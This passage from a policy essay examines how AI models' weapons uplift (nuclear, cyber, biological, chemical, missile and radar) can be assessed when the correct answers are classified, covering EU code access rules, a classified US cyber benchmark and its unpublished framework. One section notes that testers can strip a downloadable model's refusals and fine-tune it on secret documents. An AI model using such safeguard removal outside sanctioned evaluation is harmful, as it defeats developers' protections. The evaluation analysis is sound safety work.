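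This is a fair reason for not claiming to have a complete nuclear test, but a poor one for having no nuclear level, since OpenAI could set a level for theft or smuggling without knowing any weapon secrets. The reason is even weaker for radiological devices, which OpenAI puts in the same paragraph, because most of the science behind them is public. A dirty bomb would probably not kill 50 people, but the clean-up could well cost more than $1 billion. OpenAI uses each of these figures as a mark of severe harm.

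When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as though it had. This is a good precaution, but it can't work for nuclear weapons if they have no threshold. The AI Office may know more, because the public version of the framework is only a summary and the code entitles the office to the full text without redactions.

The office has hired help to judge such reports. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission asked for risk models, thresholds and new tests that would be private to the Commission. The tender was worth €9 million across six lots, one of them for CBRN, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, won the CBRN lot. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*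 (FAR.AI, 2026), it names five partners for the three-year project, none of them a weapons laboratory. They include SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and Nemesys Insights, which worked on the uplift study by Gupta and colleagues.

The consortium will therefore probably assess planning, theft and radiological attacks well, as that study did, but say little about weapon design. Its tests will also be closed to outside researchers, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, not because of classification.

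Researchers may gain more from another part of the code. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This doesn't apply if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. A European university with that access could find out what a model knows about reactor sabotage without tricking it into answering. But the developer writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and may restrict the version with few safeguards to a smaller group.

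### What downloadable models change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model without asking permission. A weapons laboratory can copy the files onto computers with no outside connection and put its most secret questions to the model without the developer knowing. The testers can remove the model's refusals and repeat a question 10,000 times. They can also train a copy on classified documents to see how much a small leak would add to the model's abilities.

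The laboratory can also easily prove which model it tested by publishing a hash of the files, which anyone who has downloaded them can check against their own copy. Researchers elsewhere can then run every unclassified test on that exact model, even years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model on its own servers.

Everyone else still has to trust the laboratory's report on the secret part, but they may be able to compare reports from governments with different interests. As an example with invented figures, suppose a Chinese company releases a model that outsiders think has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that any competent secret test detects 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one, but that the Chinese government would hide half of the bad results about a Chinese model. If China calls the model safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to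 about 6%. If the United States, which would have no reason to protect the company, calls it safe instead, the chance falls to about 2%. An American announcement that the model was dangerous would deserve more suspicion, since the United States might want to damage a competitor.

Governments may not announce that a model is dangerous, because a warning would tell would-be bomb-makers which model to download. A state might also keep quiet about a model that its own weapons scientists find useful. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from a government's silence that a model passed testing.

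Testing downloadable models also gives a rough idea of what closed ones can do. The AI Security Institute's report cites outside estimates that downloadable models are four to eight months behind. If a weapons laboratory found that a downloadable model gave real help with design, the best closed models could probably give the same help to anyone who got past their safeguards. Finding no such help would be weaker evidence about closed models, because they might have improved a good deal over those four to eight months.

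### Checks that don't need weapon secrets

For most countries, the practical course is to test AI on the topics they can grade, starting with the security of nuclear material, which Case Lackner and Kara call the most urgent concern. That topic suits international work well because several countries without nuclear weapons hold weapons-usable material. Countries could design a fictional nuclear site together, with weaknesses drawn from experience in several of them, and no participant would have to reveal which country each weakness came from.

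The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, publishes recommendations on guarding nuclear material and radioactive sources. A grader anywhere can use them to check a model's description of how a well-run site works. They are less useful for judging an attack plan, because they describe what operators should do, not where a particular operator has failed. The agency's review missions produce more specific findings. At a government's request, specialists from other countries examine how it protects its nuclear sites, and they keep what they learn confidential. Governments that accept such visits might let a similar team check a model's claims about their sites.

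Governments can also share testing methods without sharing the answers. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good testing practice and share research findings. The announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but much of what a nuclear tester needs to know applies in any field, such as how many attempts to allow and how to tell a refusal from a lack of knowledge. An Australian team that learned these methods could run a good test of radiological uplift without any American secrets.

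The United States could use the 1994 route to agree with other countries on which kinds of nuclear questions are secret, so that academics abroad would know what they could safely publish. Those academics may already be freer than their American colleagues in one respect. A researcher in Oslo who writes a test from public sources works under Norwegian law, and the American rule that weapons data are secret from the moment they are created doesn't obviously apply there.

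These methods can be very useful to a government that worries mainly about terrorists, but they are much less useful to one that fears a neighbour's secret weapons programme. The second government would have to ask a nuclear-armed state whether a model would help that programme, and that state may be the neighbour's ally.

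## Which other risk domains have the same problem

Governments also keep secrets about computer attacks, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and radar, and people can ask AI models about all of them. How far a grader without a clearance can judge the answers depends on four questions:

1. Are the correct answers secret?
2. Can outsiders find the truth by lawful experiment?
3. Is the threat information secret?
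4. Would publishing the verdict reveal a secret?

Secret answers matter much less if a tester can work them out in a laboratory or on a computer. Threat information matters for judging danger. The effect of publishing a verdict also limits how much outsiders can check afterwards.

| Domain | Correct answers secret? | Lawful experiment possible? | Threat information secret? | Would the verdict reveal a secret? |
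|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Mostly, for the details | No | Largely | Yes if detailed, hardly if broad |
| Computer attacks | Mostly not, apart from undisclosed flaws and some defences | Yes, on the tester's own machines | Partly | Only if it points to a flaw nobody has fixed |
| Biological weapons | Mostly not, apart from some work by past state programmes | Partly, with harmless stand-ins | Largely | Rarely |
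| Chemical weapons | Mostly not, with a similar exception | Partly, with harmless stand-ins | Largely | Rarely |
| Missiles | Partly, especially guidance and performance | Partly, with small rockets and simulations | Largely | Yes if detailed |
| Stealth and electronic warfare | Mostly, for particular systems | Partly, with scale models and simulations | Largely | Yes if it names a system |

The entries are rough judgements, and each domain contains easier and harder subjects. The science of radiological devices is mostly public, so their entries would be closer to those for chemical weapons than to those in the nuclear row.

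### Testing a computer attack by running it

If a model writes code meant to break into a program, a tester can install the program on an isolated machine and run the code. Many open tests use "capture the flag", in which the tester hides a string of characters on the target machine. A model that returns the string has almost certainly got in, and a short script can grade the test.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), for example, collected 40 such tasks from four hacking competitions and recorded the fastest human team's time on each, which ranged from two minutes to more than 24 hours. People who test AI models for nuclear uplift have no public equivalent of those times.

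In the earlier formula for grading errors, *s* and *p* are close to 1 for a capture-the-flag test, so the measured score is nearly the true one. Errors can still occur if, for example, a model finds the string in a file that the tester forgot to delete, or fails because the target crashed. Anyone with the logs can find such errors without a clearance.

The law restricts where testers may experiment, because breaking into someone else's computer without permission is a crime. Testers can do this by accident, as Anthropic's four incidents show. But they rarely need to experiment on other people's computers, because they can install most widely used software themselves.

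An exploit that works in the laboratory may be useless against a well-defended network, where software or staff might notice the intruder. Companies and governments keep quiet about how they detect attacks. They also know more about real attackers than outside testers do, for example which groups already have similar tools. So outsiders can measure with some confidence whether a model's attack works, but they have weaker evidence about how much it would help a particular attacker.

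### A classified benchmark for cyber capabilities

The US government nevertheless chose a classified test for cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The departments also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

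The order is slightly unclear about who sets the standard. It tells the three departments to build the benchmark and determine the threshold, but then says that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, makes "such a determination". That could mean the threshold, the ruling on each model or both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both, which is why it proposes independent assessors. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but the order doesn't give them a veto.

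The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it. Access lasts for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. The public may get the model later still. Nothing in that section of the order, it says, authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

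IAPS, a think tank, pointed out that the order doesn't say which factors will decide whether a model is covered, or how much the public will learn about them. The order mentions no other kind of weapon. In the same month, Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum ordering the NNSA to test models for nuclear risk. As far as the public record shows, the government therefore dropped an order for classified testing of nuclear risk, where secret answers matter most, and created one for a field where outsiders can check most answers themselves.

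### The framework that nobody published

The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline for the framework, but it would not say what the document contained. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see details. An official replied that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

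Officials went through the framework with companies the next day, and some of its contents then leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. The framework excludes models with downloadable weights, although a developer can't withdraw these if a test goes badly. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering adding them.

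The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. By then, Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent the group 132 pages, but officials had redacted almost everything of interest (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still could not tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies for early access, so it has an interest in the answer to the second question.

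On 30 October the government refused, saying that it could not release any part of any record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials had to provide, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Most of the others are emails to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access.

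Officials withheld the framework under three exemptions, including the one for national security. That exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified, so officials apparently regard at least some of the seven pages as classified. The index doesn't show which part, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal. Nothing in the available record indicates that the White House had published the framework by early December.

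In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) weighs the familiar argument that disclosure helps adversaries against the advantage that secrecy gives big companies that have already seen the rules. The risk of helping adversaries may justify hiding the test tasks, but it hardly justifies hiding the rules about confidentiality, access logs and the choice of partners. In August, Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

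The review seems to affect releases, despite the order's language about licensing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". In August, the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

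Outsiders can partly check a favourable verdict once the company releases the model, because anyone can then run open hacking tests on it. But if the NSA is too strict and the government holds a model back, outsiders can't test it, so the evidence of the mistake stays inside the company and the government. With nuclear uplift tests, by contrast, outsiders usually worry more about a model being wrongly called safe.

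### When the verdict is itself a warning

Encryption is the part of this field where a verdict can reveal the most. In early December 2026, the NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

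VandeHei reports that the companies had been discussing this privately with the government since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of the companies paused.

Even a vague announcement that two companies have found weaknesses in encryption gives a rival a reason to look for them, much as people who read about the *Progressive* case learned that Morland's design was worth taking seriously. But banks and software companies also learn from the announcement that they should change their encryption. Once they have, the secret loses most of its value, whereas no similar update can stop a correct bomb design from working.

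Checking the discovery is also easier than checking a bomb design, because any competent cryptographer given the method could try it on a deliberately weakened version of the system. The companies need secrecy to protect users until they upgrade, but not to check the mathematics.

### Biology and chemistry

Biologists publish most of what a grader needs to check a model's answers about their field, and they can often settle a dispute in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a large laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or ordinary internet resources. Over several weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

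About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that gap fell just short of statistical significance.

Only about nine people completed the core set, so the trial could have missed a real effect. At the usual 95% level, the results are compatible with AI raising the completion rate by about six percentage points, which would nearly double it. Still, the experimental results showed who had succeeded, because cells either grow or die. A nuclear version could measure how well people do some ordinary laboratory work, but nobody could lawfully build the real device as the final step.

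US law also forbids private individuals to make biological and chemical weapons, so testers use harmless stand-ins. These stand-ins work better than in the nuclear case because a virologist can use published research to compare the difficulty of the stand-in and the real task.

Stand-ins don't fully cover the last stage, turning an agent into a working weapon. Past state programmes studied this, but some of their records are still classified, and no ethical experiment could measure a real attack's effects on people. An uncleared grader assessing this stage has some of the same difficulties as an uncleared physicist judging a bomb design.

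Biologists withhold some test material even when it isn't classified. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, which its researchers did not release in full. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The experts' low score is a reason to check the answer key carefully, but other virologists can do that with permission from the people who wrote it and don't need a government security clearance.

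The law on publication also differs for biology. Biological research done outside government isn't automatically classified, so testers run less risk of creating classified data by accident. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on bird flu, but it could only advise. The board reconsidered after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

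Unlike nuclear testers, chemists have an international body that already checks expertise. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban, sends samples to laboratories in many countries to analyse and designates those that do well enough. The exercise tests whether they can identify chemicals, which is only part of what an uplift assessment needs. But governments without chemical weapons still have recognised specialists of their own, whom they can ask to grade much of what a model writes.

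Threat intelligence remains secret in both fields. The US State Department publishes a yearly report naming countries it believes have biological weapons programmes, but it gives little of its evidence. An outsider can therefore find out whether a model's advice works and still not know whether a particular programme needed it. For a novice working alone, a comparison group fills most of this gap, because researchers can observe where people get stuck.

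### Missiles, stealth and electronic warfare

For conventional weapons, whether assessment requires classified knowledge depends on how closely a question concerns a particular military system. University courses teach the basic physics of rockets and radar, but armed forces and their contractors hold the measurements that show how accurate a missile is, how far away a radar can detect an aircraft, or which signals will confuse that radar. A radar engineer without those measurements can say whether an idea for hiding an aircraft makes physical sense, but may be unable to say whether it would work against a particular radar.

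Early work on stealth aircraft combined public theory with secret designs and measurements. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves. An engineer at the American company Lockheed read a translation in the 1970s and used the mathematics to help predict how an aircraft's shape would appear on radar, as Ben Rich recounts in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994). An uncleared grader today could check a model's version of Ufimtsev's mathematics, but would have much more trouble checking a claim about a current aircraft.

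Outsiders can run some experiments, such as measuring how a scale model reflects radar in a shielded chamber, simulating a flight or, with the right permissions, launching a small rocket. They can also learn from wars, as independent investigators have done by examining missile wreckage in Ukraine. Jamming is harder to study because US law generally bans private individuals from operating jammers, and the military systems testers would want to jam are not for sale.

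Conventional weapons information isn't born secret. Under the general rules for national security information, officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, so a university team that worked out a good missile design from textbooks would not have created classified data. But the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

Export controls are the more common obstacle. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the main US rules on military exports, cover the technical data needed to design, build or operate listed weapons. Giving such data to a foreigner can require a licence, even when both people work in the same office. The rules exclude published information and general scientific principles. An American aerospace engineer could therefore often lawfully grade a model's detailed answers, but might not be allowed to publish them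 or discuss them with a Canadian colleague.

Many companies build rockets for civilian launches, so plenty of engineers know far more about them than textbooks contain without having seen a weapons secret. This makes missiles easier to assess than warheads. The grader's advantage may come from experience at a private company, and a developer can hire someone with that experience. Civilian experience is of little use for assessing guidance or ways of getting past missile defences.

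Allies can share some of this knowledge. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of supplier countries, coordinate limits on exports of missiles and related technology, but they can still cooperate with each other under their own laws. No general treaty bans helping another country build conventional weapons, so the United States could give an ally test questions about radar more easily than questions about nuclear warheads.

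A detailed verdict could still do harm. If an agency announced that a model had found a way to blind a named air defence radar, the radar's owner would start looking for the weakness and the owner's enemies would start trying to exploit it. A general statement that the model "needs stronger safeguards on electronic warfare" would reveal much less. Some of these secrets are short-lived, since engineers may be able to fix a radar with new software.

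For a novel weapon, there may be no known correct answers to grade a model against. A cleared expert can say whether a model's idea resembles a secret project, but if nobody has tried anything like it, the expert has to reason from general physics and engineering, as an uncleared expert would. Clearance should then help graders less, although both cleared and uncleared graders may be wrong.

Public assessments of AI uplift in conventional weapons are scarce. Conventional weapons are not among the four risks that the EU's code requires developers to assess, or the main areas of testing listed in the 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department announced a taskforce, TRAINS, to coordinate government testing of models in fields that included "conventional military capabilities". The taskforce does not appear to have published a study of missiles,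 stealth or jamming. Some of this uplift could be studied well in the open, for example by testing whether a model speeds up engineers' work on a civilian rocket.

### Where secrecy is a choice

Nuclear weapon design is the only domain in the table that combines secret answers, a ban on the decisive experiment and a law that can make a private tester's work secret from the start. Stealth and electronic warfare come closest. Judging whether a method defeats a particular radar requires data that only a military or its contractors hold, and outsiders usually can't repeat the measurement. But a tester can publish good work on the underlying physics without worrying that such a law already makes it secret.

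Assessments of missile, biological and chemical risks share part of this problem. Uncleared specialists can judge most of the technical steps. They need government help mainly to learn what real adversaries lack and to judge the stages that nobody is allowed to test. A developer could get a sound result without keeping the whole assessment secret, by having uncleared specialists grade the accuracy of the model's answers and consulting cleared analysts about the threat.

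Most of the secrecy in cyber testing is optional. The NSA has good reason to hide a test that relies on flaws it has not disclosed, but a tester can keep questions from developers without classifying them. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology is building an evaluation platform with exclusive data. Publishing the procedural parts of the seven-page framework would not change any model's score.

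VandeHei argues for the NSA's role on different grounds, saying it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. That may be true, but it is a claim about the agency's workforce, not its classified knowledge. Congress could fund another agency to hire skilled hackers, who could start grading exploits before their clearances came through, whereas newly hired physicists at the NNSA would need clearances before they could look up the answer to a detailed question about a warhead.
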